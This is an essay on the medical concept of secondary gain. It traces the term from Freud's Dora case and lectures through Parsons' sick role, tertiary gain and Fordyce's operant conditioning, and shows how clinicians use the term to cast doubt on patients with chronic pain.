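# Secondary gain in medicine: the concept, the evidence and its use to discredit patients

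## What it means to gain from being ill

Secondary gain is a medical term for a benefit that a person receives from other people or institutions because they are ill. Money is the usual example, but care, sympathy and release from work or housework also count. The term began in psychoanalysis, where Sigmund Freud used it to explain why neurotic symptoms last, and psychiatrists, neurologists and pain specialists later adopted it. Many clinicians now use it as a warning, and a doctor who writes "secondary gain" in a patient's notes often means that colleagues should hesitate before believing the patient. The main dispute about the term is whether a benefit can justify that hesitation. The dispute arises partly because people use the term for quite different claims.

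Take a warehouse worker who hurts his back lifting a crate. Six months later it still hurts. He receives a disability payment every month, his wife has taken over the shopping, and his son does the heavy jobs around the house. A doctor looks at this and records secondary gain. The doctor could mean any of four things:

1. The worker gets a benefit from being ill.
2. The benefit influences what he does or what he reports.
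3. The benefit causes his pain, or keeps it going.
4. He is feigning the pain.

### What each claim would take to prove

A letter from the insurer and a conversation with the family are enough to establish whether the worker gets a benefit, so nobody needs to examine his back or his motives.

Showing that payments influence a man's behaviour requires a comparison. One could follow the same man before and after his payments change, or compare him with workers who have similar injuries but different insurance. If he stays at home longer than an uninsured colleague, that is some evidence that the money affects his behaviour, but the two men might be in the same pain, and the colleague might be unable to afford time off. It is plausible that benefits influence people. Fishbain (1998), in *Somatization, Secondary Gain, and Chronic Pain*, judged the research on pain and secondary gain to be weak,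 but still accepted that disability benefits change patients' behaviour and that a spouse's solicitous response to pain can act as a gain.

It is much harder to show that the benefit causes or maintains the pain. The pain itself, and not just the sick leave or the complaint, would have to be absent or shorter without the benefit. Payments go to people who cannot work, so those with the worst back pain will tend to receive the most money even if the money has no effect on their pain. Researchers also cannot measure pain directly. They rely on patients' reports and behaviour, and a benefit could change both without changing the pain. In the worker's case, the payments began after the injury, so they cannot explain how the pain started, though they might in principle help to explain why it has lasted. Doctors once used "compensation neurosis", a disputed label, for persistent symptoms that the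 prospect of a payment supposedly maintained.

Feigning depends on intention, which is difficult to observe. In *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, Yogarajah, Teodoro and Agrawal (2026) say it can be established definitively only if the person admits to it or other evidence shows a major inconsistency between what the person reports and does. One of their examples is a patient who reports being unable to walk but is filmed by surveillance playing football. Whether a video shows an inconsistency depends on what the patient said. Film of the warehouse worker lifting a crate would contradict "I can never lift anything", but not "I can lift on a good day and I feel worse afterwards".

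Smaller mismatches between reported and observed symptoms are weak evidence of deception, because people are poor judges of their own symptoms. Yogarajah and colleagues describe a study in which people with tremor wore a motion sensor for five days and kept a diary of when they shook. Those with tremor from an identifiable neurological disease overestimated its duration by 28 percent, and those with a functional tremor (one without the structural damage that would usually explain it) by 65 percent. The reviewers treat these errors as unintentional. Symptom exaggeration, reporting or showing more than the assessor thinks the condition explains, therefore need not be deliberate. A patient who sits fairly comfortably and rates the pain at ten out of ten may be describing the worst it has ever been, or how overwhelming the whole situation feels.

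Assessors also use two kinds of validity test. According to *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology*, performance validity tests assess whether a person's cognitive test results are credible, and symptom validity tests assess whether their account of their symptoms is credible. Yogarajah and colleagues warn against equating a poor result with deception unless other evidence supports it, since pain, fatigue and trouble with attention can also cause poor results.

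Accepting one of the four claims does not necessarily make the next more likely. Feigning and maintenance are rival explanations of the same pain. If the payments keep the worker's pain going, he is telling the truth when he says it hurts, although he could still overstate it. When a doctor records "secondary gain" without saying which claim is meant, the next reader can choose the worst one.

### How a benefit turns into a cause

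A popular formula gets both primary and secondary gain wrong. It says that with primary gain a person cannot go to work because of an illness, whereas with secondary gain the person is ill in order not to go to work. In psychoanalytic theory, primary gain is the relief from inner conflict that forming a symptom brings. Being unable to work is an ordinary effect of illness. The formula also makes motive part of the definition of secondary gain, so anyone who confirms that a warehouse worker with back pain receives a payment would seem to have discovered, with no further inquiry, why his back hurts.

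A better definition leaves the cause of the symptom open. Fishbain quotes the psychiatrist Arthur Barsky, who defines secondary gains as "acceptable or legitimate interpersonal advantages" that result from having the symptom of a physical disease. This wording doesn't imply that the patient wants the advantages, or that they produce the symptom. But it is hard to keep the term neutral. Fishbain's own list of gains includes benefits such as sympathy, money and access to drugs, but also the gratification of an old wish for revenge on an employer or insurer, which assumes a motive.

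Reference works differ, sometimes within the same publication, on whether secondary gain is only a benefit of being ill or also a reason for the symptoms. The Johns Hopkins Guides' *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder (Conversion Disorder)* gives the example of a patient who may miss work and gets compensation as the result of a medical condition, which describes only a benefit. Lenihan's *Factitious Disorder*, in the same guide, gives the example of a patient who feigns illness to avoid work or collect disability compensation. The Encyclopedia of Pain's *Abnormal Illness Affirming States* (2007) covers a group of diagnoses in which secondary gain "is believed to be important to the production" of symptoms, so the category itself includes the causal claim.

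Clinicians reason the same way in practice. One family doctor told the interviewers for *Management of chronic non-cancer pain by primary care physicians* that with chronic pain one has to keep an eye on disability insurance and the situation at work. The doctor added that there comes a time "when the pain should not go away anymore", because recovery could cost the patient a pension. Only a few of the doctors in the study voiced such suspicions, but their reasoning uses the existence of a pension to explain why pain persists, without evidence linking the two.

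Swiergosz, Kasdan and Wilhelmi (2017), in *The Unexpected Hand Patient*, go further and advise doctors to suspect malingering when objective findings do not support the symptoms and there is secondary gain. But an honest patient can easily meet both conditions. Doctors fail to find an adequate physical explanation for many real symptoms, and almost anyone hurt at work in a country with injury insurance could benefit from a claim.

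Fishbain points out that researchers also lack operational criteria for secondary gain, meaning an agreed procedure for deciding when it is present. In one of the studies he reviews, the psychiatrist Tom Craig and his colleagues rated events in patients' lives for their potential to bring secondary gain, on a four-point scale from none to marked. Fishbain objects that such a rating shows that a patient had an opportunity for gain, but not that the opportunity influenced the patient's behaviour.

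### Malingering, factitious disorder and functional neurological disorder

Doctors who suspect that a benefit lies behind a symptom usually have one of three conditions in mind.

Malingering is deliberately feigning or exaggerating symptoms for an external reward. *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* quotes examples from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual: avoiding military duty or work, obtaining compensation or drugs, and evading prosecution. Psychiatrists do not class malingering as an illness.

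In factitious disorder a person also feigns or produces symptoms on purpose, but without an obvious external reward. The traditional explanation is that the person wants to be a patient.

Functional neurological disorder, formerly called hysteria and then conversion disorder, consists of real, involuntary symptoms such as weakness, tremor or seizures without the structural damage that would usually explain them. Neurologists diagnose it from positive signs such as Hoover's sign, in which a weak leg regains strength when the patient's attention is elsewhere.

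Two questions distinguish the three conditions. The last row adds a case of organic disease, the term used in older studies for illness with identifiable bodily damage or disease.

| Condition | Does the person produce the symptom deliberately? | Is the motive an external reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Malingering | Yes | Yes |
| Factitious disorder | Yes | No; traditionally, a wish to be a patient |
| Functional neurological disorder | No | No; the symptom is involuntary |
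| Organic disease, such as a broken leg | No | No |

Secondary gain has no row in the table because it describes a patient's circumstances, and a patient in any of the rows can have it. Someone with a broken leg may get sick pay, visitors, lifts to the hospital and an insurance settlement. These are all secondary gains, but nobody thinks they caused the fracture, because it shows on an X-ray. The warehouse worker may have no such image, but a doctor can't infer the origin of his pain from his payments, just as they couldn't infer the cause of the fracture from the settlement.

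The diagnostic manuals have moved towards this view, though unevenly. *Life events and escape in conversion disorder* quotes the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's classification, which stated that the disability usually seems to help the patient escape "an unpleasant conflict". *Psychiatrists' Understanding and Management of Conversion Disorder* explains that the DSM-5 of 2013 instead dropped the requirements to find a preceding stressor and to exclude feigning, so the diagnosis now rests mainly on the neurological evidence.

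Real cases are less tidy than the table. Eisendrath (1996), in *When Munchausen Becomes Malingering*, describes a man of 32 whose arm wound stayed open for four years. Surgeons found foreign bodies recently placed in the tissue. The wound nearly healed whenever the arm was in a cast, but within two days of one cast coming off it appeared to be swelling with infection again. Some of his earlier arm injuries had brought no apparent gain, and about half were connected in some way with disability payments. By the end he was suing several of his doctors while others considered amputation. The consulting psychiatrist concluded that he had a factitious disorder that at times shifted into malingering, partly because nobody would expect a pure malingerer to sacrifice a limb for a settlement. The foreign bodies and the healing under casts are good evidence that he was deliberately keeping the wound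 from healing. The account of his motives is far more speculative, and Yogarajah and colleagues suspect that expert opinions about motive often reflect the expert's own biases.

The same person can also have both involuntary and feigned symptoms. *Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder* (Berlot, Pollak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2.2 percent of patients diagnosed with functional neurological disorder also had a record of malingering or factitious disorder, although such a record shows only what a clinician concluded.

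Psychiatrists also disagree about which gains are secondary. Eisendrath limits the term to external or material rewards and counts the satisfaction of being a patient as primary gain, while Fishbain counts that satisfaction as secondary. If secondary gain includes every benefit that comes from other people, it includes a nurse's attention, and factitious disorder involves secondary gain after all, though not a financial one.

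### The sick role

Illness regularly brings benefits because societies attach them to it. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued in *The Social System* (1951) that being sick is a social role as well as a bodily condition, with its own exemptions and duties. A sick person may stay away from work and other obligations, depending on how severe the illness is. Others also do not expect the sick to recover by an effort of will; Parsons remarks that nobody can mend a fractured leg by "will power". To keep these exemptions, the sick person must want to get well, seek competent help and cooperate with it.

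Someone has to decide who counts as ill, and Parsons compared the physician's role in this decision to that of a court of appeal. He thought this gatekeeping protected society against malingering, but he also noticed that people often resist admitting they are ill, and their families have to send them to bed.

On this account, the warehouse worker's time off and his wife's help are part of being accepted as ill. He would have no secondary gain only if his employer, insurer and family all refused to believe him. The role suits him less well because it fits short illnesses best. Varul (2010), in *Talcott Parsons, the Sick Role and Chronic Illness*, writes that the concept has become problematic as chronic illness has grown in importance. Parsons replied to critics on this point in *The Sick Role and the Role of the Physician Reconsidered* (1975). He wrote that where a cure is impossible, the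 duty to recover becomes a duty to manage the condition, and he gave the example of diabetes, which he had himself. But a blood test can confirm diabetes, while a man whose back has hurt for years has to keep persuading people that he is still due the exemption.

The exemptions also have drawbacks. Parsons lists the loss of normal activities and enjoyments, humiliation at being unable to function, and disrupted relationships. *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain* notes that some people with chronic pain lose their income and come to depend on insurers or the state. Such drawbacks are called secondary loss, while a benefit that somebody else draws from the illness, such as a lawyer's share of a settlement, is a tertiary gain. The worker's monthly payment is a gain compared with having neither wage nor payment, but it may well be a loss compared with his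 old wage.

Parsons wrote that the exemptions "may become objects of a 'secondary gain'" which the patient is motivated, usually unconsciously, to obtain or keep. His usage is narrower than Barsky's because it requires a motive as well as a benefit, and the words "may become" allow for patients who have the benefit without the motive. In 1975 he added that many illnesses have nothing to do with motivation, and that "any simple formula" on the subject would probably mislead. The idea that a patient can hold on to an illness without knowing it came from psychoanalysis, in which Parsons had trained.

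## Freud's primary and secondary gain

Freud's account begins with a conflict inside the patient, and money and sympathy come into it only later. Suppose a woman is nursing her demanding father and one day badly wants to hit him. The wish horrifies her and she pushes it out of awareness, a process Freud called repression. In his theory, the wish stays active in the unconscious. Later her right arm goes limp, and her doctors find nothing wrong with the nerves or muscles.

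Freud would have treated the limp arm as a compromise. Fine's *Flight into Illness* quotes his formula of 1900, in which one portion of a symptom fulfils the unconscious wish and another comes from the part of the mind that opposes it. The woman can't hit anyone with a limp arm, so the opposing part of her mind prevails. But her father now has to manage without her help, which is a small, disguised way of hurting him. She also never has to learn what she wanted to do or decide what to do about it.

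The relief from that conflict is the primary gain. The woman need not feel better for it, and she may feel much worse, since she now has a useless arm. Freud claimed only that the symptom spares her the harder mental work of facing the conflict, and he called this way out a "flight into illness". The analyst can observe only the limp arm and has to infer the wish, the repression and the relief.

### Freud corrects himself

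Freud discussed the motives for being ill in the case history of "Dora", his name for an eighteen-year-old patient. He finished a draft in January 1901 and published it in 1905 as *Fragment of an analysis of a case of hysteria*. He then held that such motives play no part in starting an illness. In his view, the symptom is at first of no use to the patient, who may find a use for it later. Freud compared such a patient to a labourer who was crippled by a fall and now lives by begging. He wrote that it would be unwise to expect the man to look blissful if a miracle-worker offered to straighten his leg.

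Freud's claim that motives for illness only come afterwards did not fit the rest of the case history. He almost immediately described women who fall ill partly to win consideration from a husband who otherwise shows them none, a motive that exists before the illness. In 1923 he added a number of footnotes for the edition of his collected writings (Marcus, 1974), including one that withdrew the claim and separated primary from secondary gain.

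Fine quotes the footnote's remark that the motive for being ill is "invariably the gaining of some advantage". Freud counted inner relief as an advantage and thought that every neurosis brought some, so he did not mean that every patient wanted an external benefit such as a pension. Out of context, though, the remark reads like an accusation against every patient.

Freud also divided primary gain into two parts. The internal part is the relief that illness brings, and the external part consists of outside circumstances that give a person a further motive for falling ill, such as a husband who is kind to his wife only when she is ill. Later writers mostly call the external part secondary gain.

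| Advantage | Example | Freud's term in 1923 | Common later term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from an inner conflict | The woman with the limp arm never has to face her wish | Primary gain (internal part) | Primary gain |
| An outside benefit that helps to bring the illness on | A husband has to spare his sick wife | Primary gain (external part) | Secondary gain |
| A use that an existing illness acquires | An injured workman begs | Secondary gain | Secondary gain |

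Freud used "secondary" to mean later in time, so by definition his secondary gain could not explain how an illness began. Most medical writing since has used the word to mean coming from outside the patient. A doctor who uses it in this newer sense can therefore wrongly cite Freud for the claim that secondary gain caused an illness.

### The wife, the workman and the camel

Freud gave his fullest account of gain in the twenty-fourth of his *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis*, which he delivered at the University of Vienna during the First World War and Joan Riviere translated into English (Freud, 1922). He began with the ego, his name for the part of the mind that a person experiences as "I" and that deals with the outside world. He thought the ego's interest in illness was easiest to see in soldiers whose neuroses came from the terrors of war. Their wish for safety could probably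 not produce the illness by itself, he said, but it could keep the illness going until the danger had passed or they had received some compensation for it.

Freud's main example of an outside advantage is a woman whose husband treats her brutally. He told his audience that she will fairly regularly take refuge in a neurosis if she has the disposition for it and sees no other way out, such as taking a lover, leaving, supporting herself or finding a better husband. She may also still be sexually attached to the man. Once she is ill, her husband has to spare her, spend money on her and let her go away for a while. She can complain to a doctor about her illness, though she probably dare not complain about her marriage. Freud added that she can use the illness to protect herself or misuse it for revenge.

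The example is good evidence that illness can be useful to someone with very little power, but much weaker evidence that this usefulness helped to make the wife ill. Freud described a type of patient and gave no names or numbers. Years of brutality could also make a woman ill without any advantage to her, and she might well improve away from home because nobody there was hurting her. Her improvement would therefore fit either explanation. Telling them apart would require finding women who suffered the same treatment but whose husbands gave them nothing for being ill.

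Freud called the wife too "cowardly" or too conventional to take a lover, but his advice to doctors was kinder. He warned them not to expect much from treatment when the outside advantage is large and the patient can't get it any other way. This implies that the wife may need money of her own or somewhere else to live more than she needs an analyst. Freud also accepted that a neurosis is sometimes the least harmful solution available, and that a doctor who sees this will "silently and considerately retire".

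Freud then raised the objection that the ego might want the neurosis, and create it, because illness brings such advantages. He replied that the ego may merely be accepting an illness it could not have prevented and making the best of it. He also thought this was usually a bad bargain, because the symptoms hurt about as much as the conflict they replaced, and quite possibly more. The patient would like to lose the pain but keep the advantage, and cannot. Freud used this to explain why the patients who complained most bitterly were often the hardest to help. Their complaints could be sincere even if they resisted the cure.

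In the lecture, Freud reuses the injured labourer of 1905 to illustrate secondary gain in his own sense of the term. A capable workman loses his trade through an accident. He gets a small regular payment and learns to use his injury to beg. He lives much worse than before, but his livelihood now depends on the injury that ruined his old life. If somebody healed him, he would lose his income at once and might not be able to return to his former work.

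The man in this story deceives no one. His injury is real and came before the money, and his mixed feelings about a cure are sensible. The warehouse worker with the bad back is in a similar position, and may also wonder what he would live on if his payments stopped before he could lift crates again.

But the comparison only partly supports Freud's argument that later uses strengthen a neurosis and help it to last. It shows why a person might be reluctant to lose a disability, but leaves open whether the benefit can prolong one, since the man's leg would be just as bad if nobody gave him a coin. Freud used a metaphor for this persistence, saying that an illness that has lasted long enough displays "something like a self-preservative instinct", but he did not explain how this would work.

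The third illustration comes from a series of cartoons on the intelligence of animals in *Fliegende Blätter*, a German humorous weekly. A man is riding a camel along a narrow mountain path, with a rock wall on one side and an abyss on the other, when a lion blocks the way. The rider sees no escape, but the camel avoids the lion by jumping into the abyss, taking him with it. Freud said that neurosis usually helps the patient about as much as the jump helped the rider.

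The most important detail of the joke for the theory is that the camel jumped without the rider deciding to, so the rider can hardly be blamed. Freud compared the leap to the forming of a symptom, which he called "after all an automatic process". He then made the point less clear by remarking that it would be more honourable to go down fighting, "if there be a choice".

Freud told his audience not to underestimate the practical importance of the advantage through illness, but also not to "be too much impressed by its theoretical significance". A doctor treating the mistreated wife, for example, has to consider what she would lose by getting well, but should not conclude that she became ill in order to get it.

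Freud gave this warning partly because he was quarrelling with Alfred Adler, a former colleague who had broken with him and who gave the ego's aims a far larger role in neurosis. In *Ordinary Nervousness*, the same lecture in an earlier English translation, Freud objects that anyone who follows Adler will be unable to explain a single detail of how symptoms form. Freud's own theory held that the driving force was sexual and unconscious, and too much attention to practical advantages threatened it. His advice may still be right, but he played down outside gain mainly because he preferred another hidden cause, and had no particular wish to protect patients from suspicion. He was also a little less dismissive of outside gain in the footnote of 1923 than in the camel story, since he accepted there that outside advantages can contribute to the onset of an illness.

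### Dora's "no"

Freud treated Dora, whose real name was Ida Bauer, for about eleven weeks in 1900, according to No Subject's *Dora (case study)*. She had attacks of coughing, breathlessness and lost voice, and she had written a farewell note to her parents. Her father, who brought her to Freud, was having an affair with a family friend whom Freud calls Frau K. Dora had accused Frau K.'s husband, Herr K., of making an advance to her during a walk by a lake. Herr K. said she had imagined it, and her father agreed with him. When she felt bitter, Dora thought her father had handed her over to Herr K. in exchange for Herr K.'s silence about the affair.

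Freud accepted that the scene by the lake had happened and that the affair was real, though the others had denied both. He saw that Dora's father wanted him to talk her out of her suspicions, and he refused. But he trusted his own inferences over her word about what she felt and wanted.

She told him, for instance, that Herr K. had got her alone in his office when she was fourteen, seized her and kissed her, and that she had felt disgust and run away. The *Fragment* calls her behaviour "entirely and completely hysterical", because Freud thought that a healthy girl would have felt sexual excitement. He concluded that she had been in love with Herr K. for years.

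The question of gain came up through Dora's observation that Frau K. fell ill whenever her husband came home. Dora had worked out that illness let Frau K. avoid sex with him. In a passage that Marcus quotes, Freud told Dora that her own ill-health was "just as much actuated by motives" as Frau K.'s. He said she was trying to separate her father from Frau K. by frightening him or winning his pity.

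The guess was reasonable, since Dora did want the affair to end and her father had ignored everything else she tried. Freud also made a testable prediction. He was convinced that she would recover at once if her father told her he had given up Frau K. for the sake of her health. But he told Dora he hoped her father would not do this, because she would then learn how powerful a weapon her illness was. Freud therefore opposed the one step that might have shown whether the motive was keeping her ill. Even a recovery would have needed careful interpretation, since the end of the affair would also have removed a source of real distress.

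Freud looked for evidence in the timing of Dora's symptoms. She told him that her attacks of lost voice usually lasted three to six weeks, and that Herr K.'s absences lasted three to six weeks too. Freud inferred that she lost her voice when the man she loved was away, because there was then nobody she wanted to talk to. The attacks should therefore have coincided with the absences. He thought they had at first, but later they did not. He explained that Dora must have needed to hide the coincidence so that it would not betray her secret, and that the length of the attacks remained as "a trace of their original significance". He thus took the early match as support for his theory without counting the later mismatch against it.

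He treated Dora's disagreement in much the same way. He wrote that an inquirer must not "rest content with the first 'no'" from a patient, because people try to hide the very material that makes them ill. He treated an interpretation as right if Dora accepted it, and took her rejection, which psychoanalysts call resistance, as a sign of how strongly she was repressing the truth. In *Ordinary Nervousness*, he recalls questioning nervous patients about their sex lives early in his practice and holding "obstinately" to his conjectures until he had forced the patients to confirm them. He admits that some of them then preferred to see other doctors.

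In *Was Dora 'ill'?*, Stadlen follows one such inference in detail and calls the argument circular. Some words Dora used in telling a dream reminded Freud, but not Dora, of two obscure anatomical terms for parts of the female genitals. Freud conceded that even physicians rarely used the terms, but decided that she must have had them in mind and so must have read them in an encyclopaedia. Dora said she had consulted an encyclopaedia only once, to look up appendicitis when her cousin had it, and Freud then made the appendicitis part of the interpretation.

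People sometimes deny motives that they have, so Freud was right that a denial does not prove the motive is absent. But he gave Dora no answer that would have counted against his claim. This difficulty arises with hidden motives in general. He had also said that her motive was unconscious, so she could not check it by searching her memory. She could only take his word for it or deny it, and he would treat a denial as further evidence that he was right.

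Dora ended the treatment without warning. Freud called this "an unmistakable act of vengeance" and thought she also wanted to harm herself. The Library of Congress' *Fragment of a Case of Hysteria* describes how he later faulted his own technique, saying he had failed to notice in time that she was transferring her hostile feelings towards her father onto him. But Dora, who was eighteen, had an ordinary reason to stop coming, because Freud kept telling her that she loved the man she had accused.

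### The need to be ill

In the 1920s Freud tried to explain why some patients got worse when they were praised or when their treatment seemed to be going well. The outside advantages of being ill could not easily account for this. He proposed that these patients had an unconscious sense of guilt and needed punishment, and that their suffering served as the punishment and relieved the guilt. He came to describe this need to be ill or to suffer as a separate obstacle to recovery.

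A patient with a need to be ill wants the illness itself, whereas the beggar puts up with his bad leg because it brings in money, and would presumably take the money without the bad leg if he could. Freud claimed that a neurosis that had resisted all treatment could vanish when the patient made a miserable marriage, lost a fortune or developed a dangerous disease, because the new misery met the same need. If the patient had been seeking comfort or money from the neurosis, these misfortunes should not have relieved it.

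Psychoanalytic writers have also combined the two ideas, suggesting that a patient might consciously want a payment and that this wish might make the symptoms feel worse without the patient realizing it. But a need to be ill is no easier to observe than the conflict behind the woman's limp arm, and adding it makes the theory harder to refute. Secondary gain can explain why a patient stays ill while receiving a pension, and the need to suffer can explain a recovery after the patient loses everything.

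Freud kept the idea of secondary gain even though his later work placed the obstacle to recovery inside the patient, where it no longer depended on pensions or attentive relatives. In 1926 he still listed the gain from illness among the things that make patients resist treatment, alongside the need for punishment.

The terms "primary gain" and "secondary gain" have never had settled meanings. The psychiatrist Jay Katz reviewed both at length in 1963, and the title of *The Multiple Meanings of Secondary Gain* (van Egmond, 2003) shows that the second was still ambiguous forty years later. Some of the confusion goes back to Freud, who changed his mind about when motives enter an illness and corrected himself in a footnote.

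### What Freud offered as evidence

Nobody had tested this theory when psychiatrists adopted it. Freud was fairly open about how little evidence he could offer. In the first of his *Introductory Lectures* he told his audience that they could learn psychoanalysis only "by hearsay", because a patient will not speak freely in front of a third person. He then asked on their behalf how anyone could be convinced of it without objective evidence, and answered that they should study their own minds or, better, undergo analysis themselves.

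Undergoing analysis is a reasonable way for a student to learn the technique, but it is a poor test of whether the theory is true. Students learn to interpret their own thoughts from someone who already accepts the theory, and any who remain unconvinced will probably leave. Those who stay will tend to agree with one another whether or not the theory is right.

Freud suggested a better standard in the same lecture when he said that we believe historians about Alexander the Great because they have no evident motive to mislead us and the old sources more or less agree. His account of gain does badly by that standard. The only witnesses to Dora's sessions were Freud, whose theory was at stake, and Dora, who disagreed with him. Freud wrote the case history from memory after the treatment ended, though he recorded the wording of her two dreams straight after the sessions.

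Parts of the theory could still be tested. If Freud was right about outside advantages, patients who stand to lose a great deal by recovering should respond worse to treatment than equally ill patients who do not. If he was right about traumatic neuroses, some people should improve once the danger is over or the compensation has arrived. Freud tested neither prediction. He reported conclusions from his own practice, and the doctors who adopted his terms had little else to rely on.

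## Tertiary gain, secondary loss and the widening of the term

Freud used secondary gain mainly to explain why neuroses last. By the 1970s psychiatrists were also describing it in patients who undoubtedly had a physical disease. In *Secondary Gain in Long-Term Hemodialysis Patients*, Dansak (1972) reported on two such patients. He argued that people on long-term dialysis live under heavy stress but may also get gratifications from their illness that they refuse to give up, and that this had caused difficulties for the dialysis unit. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but if Dansak interpreted them correctly, secondary gain can occur even with a disease as plainly physical as kidney failure.

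### Other people's gains

In 1973 Dansak used the name "tertiary gain" for the benefits that someone other than the patient seeks or gets from the patient's illness. The psychiatrists Bokan, Ries and Katon applied the term to chronic pain in 1981. It suits chronic pain well because a person who has been in pain for years will usually see several doctors, file a claim and perhaps hire a lawyer.

Other people could benefit from the warehouse worker's bad back. His wife may get sympathy from her friends, or a share of any settlement. A pain clinic that gives him monthly injections charges for each one. His lawyer may take a percentage of the settlement, and so earns more if the injury looks worse. Less obviously, the insurer can benefit too. It has to pay for his illness, but employers buy its coverage because they fear such injuries, and it can save money on his claim by paying less or stopping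 payments sooner.

Those savings can be large. Reed Group's *Cornerstones of Disability Prevention* (2018) cites an estimate that 5 percent of workers' compensation cases account for 80 to 85 percent of the total cost. Many of the most expensive claims began as common complaints such as low back pain, which usually keep people off work for only a few days.

The people who judge whether the worker is ill may therefore profit from their judgment. An insurer that decides he is exaggerating keeps the money it would have paid him. A doctor hired by the insurer to examine him earns a fee and may hope for more work if the report suits the insurer. A doctor hired by the worker's lawyer has the opposite incentive. These incentives don't prove that anyone judges dishonestly, but anyone who doubts the worker because he receives a monthly payment has the same kind of reason to doubt the examiner.

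According to Kutz (2015), in *Social Roles as Predicting Factors on the Effect of Gains and Losses*, Dansak originally thought of the person seeking tertiary gain as having some self-serving intent. Kwan, Ferrari and Friel removed the intent from the definition in 2001. They argued that people around a patient often receive such benefits without seeking them, and that problems start only when a desire for the benefit begins to drive their behaviour. Under their definition, the wife has a tertiary gain as soon as a friend is kind to her about her husband's back, whereas Dansak's would also require her to want the kindness.

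Some writers think that relatives can help to keep an illness going. The Institute of Medicine's *Illness Behavior and the Experience of Pain* (1987), part of a report that the American disability system had requested, describes couples for whom one partner's pain is a way to avoid other problems in the marriage. Both partners may then maintain the pain behaviour without realizing it. The committee conceded that well-controlled research on such families was lacking, and noted that researchers very commonly find more stress-related illness in the spouses of people with chronic pain. The worker's wife may get sympathy, but she also does his share of the housework and lives on a smaller household income.

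### Rewards without a hidden wish

The American psychologist Wilbert Fordyce changed the idea of gain more deeply by dropping the hidden motive. Fordyce, who worked in the rehabilitation department of the University of Washington, drew on operant conditioning, the theory that people and animals are more likely to repeat a behaviour when something favourable follows it.

In a 1993 interview, which appears in Liebeskind's *Oral History Interview with Wilbert E. Fordyce* (2001), Fordyce described how this began. In the 1960s his ward had a patient, a chemist with rheumatoid arthritis, who still moved very little although his disease was in remission. One Thursday the chemist said he could not bear even the touch of his sleeve on his arm, and he stayed in bed. The next day a visiting psychologist lectured on how strongly other people's reactions can influence behaviour. On the Monday, outside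 the chemist's door, Fordyce suggested to his two medical colleagues that they all look out of the window whenever the man mentioned pain.

They did this for two or three minutes, turning back to him each time he stopped. After they left, he got up, dressed and went to do his exercises. By Tuesday he had worked out what they were doing and complained to the nurses, but he never missed another session.

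Fordyce was astonished, though he admitted he could not claim cause and effect. The chemist might have been about to improve after four days in bed, or he might have been angry enough to get up. The chemist also had a good reason to stop talking about pain to doctors who turned their heads away, whether or not he was in less pain, though that would explain his silence better than his exercise.

Fordyce and a colleague, Roy Fowler, then noted that rest and medication also regularly follow pain behaviour on a hospital ward. Pain behaviour is the visible and audible signs of pain, such as groaning, limping or asking for a pill. A patient who exercises until it hurts and then lies down is rewarded for hurting, and a painkiller given in response to a complaint rewards complaining.

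Their treatment changed when patients rested and took painkillers. Patients exercised up to a quota before resting, and they took their painkillers by the clock, whether or not they were in pain. The staff mixed the drug into cherry syrup to hide its taste and colour, so that they could change the dose without the patient knowing.

The first patient Fordyce and his colleagues treated this way took wrecked cars apart for a living. A car had fallen on him when a jack broke, and after surgery and two years without work, he was walking with canes and had an addiction when he arrived. After treatment, he went back to his physically demanding job. The next two patients also did well, and in 1968 the team published a single case history and then a series of three cases. They had at most three beds and could not randomly assign patients to a control group. The results were striking, but they did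 not show how much of the improvement came from the changed rewards and how much came from exercise, a different dose or the staff's enthusiasm.

Fordyce's account differs from Freud's mainly in that it doesn't require the patient to wish for what the illness brings. Suppose the warehouse worker groans as he bends for a shopping bag, and his wife takes it from him. Freud would have looked for a wish that her help satisfied, while Fordyce would have looked at what happened the last few times he groaned. If groaning usually brings help, the worker may come to groan more, without planning it or wanting to be ill. The Institute of Medicine says such learning can happen "without the awareness of the individual".

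The reward need not even come from another person. *Learning and Unlearning of Pain* lists three ways in which Fordyce thought pain behaviour becomes established:

- Other people respond to it with attention or pity.
- It brings relief, for instance when the patient takes up a posture that hurts less.
- Nobody rewards healthy behaviour such as exercise.

In Fordyce's theory, the pain relief a patient gets from lying down can strengthen a habit, just as a wife's sympathy can. But this relief is hardly a secondary gain in the usual sense, since no one gives the patient anything.

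The two theories also lead to different predictions. If groaning is a habit strengthened by attention, it should become rarer when staff respond instead to something else the patient does, such as taking a longer walk. If the pain meets an inner need, withdrawing attention should fail and may leave the patient feeling more neglected and despondent. Staff can test Fordyce's prediction by counting groans and timing walks, but nobody could test Freud's claims about Dora in this way.

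It is less clear whether rewards change the pain as well as the behaviour. *Learning and Unlearning of Pain* states that researchers have shown that the sensation can be conditioned. A recent laboratory experiment, *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional‐Motivational and Sensory‐Discriminative Pain Responses*, had more mixed results. Participants avoided pain faster and more successfully when they earned money for doing so, but not when they got the money regardless of what they did. Paying them to tell painful stimuli apart did not make them better at it, although earlier work with a similar task had found an effect. Researchers have also tested the theory on patients by studying spouses' responses and disability payments.

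Early behaviourists probably oversimplified the theory. According to *Psychosocial factors and their role in chronic pain*, they assumed a direct causal link between pain and its rewards and left out the patient's emotional state and physical vulnerability. Even so, their theory does not support accusing patients of lying. The New Zealand *Guide to Assessing Psychosocial Yellow Flags in Acute Low Back Pain* states that learning increasingly shapes pain behaviour as a problem continues. It also tells doctors that such behaviour is normal, usually comes from fear of injury, and is not the same as malingering.

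### Seventeen ways to gain

Psychiatrists were meanwhile defining secondary gain in conflicting ways. The definition Barsky published with Gerald Klerman in 1983 covers only "acceptable or legitimate" advantages. The DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American diagnostic manual, described secondary gain as obtaining external benefits or evading unpleasant duties. A man who gets a pension by fraud has a secondary gain under the manual's wording but not under Barsky and Klerman's, because the pension isn't legitimate. A doctor who follows Barsky and Klerman can hardly use the term as an accusation, while the manual's word "evade" suggests that the patient is dodging something.

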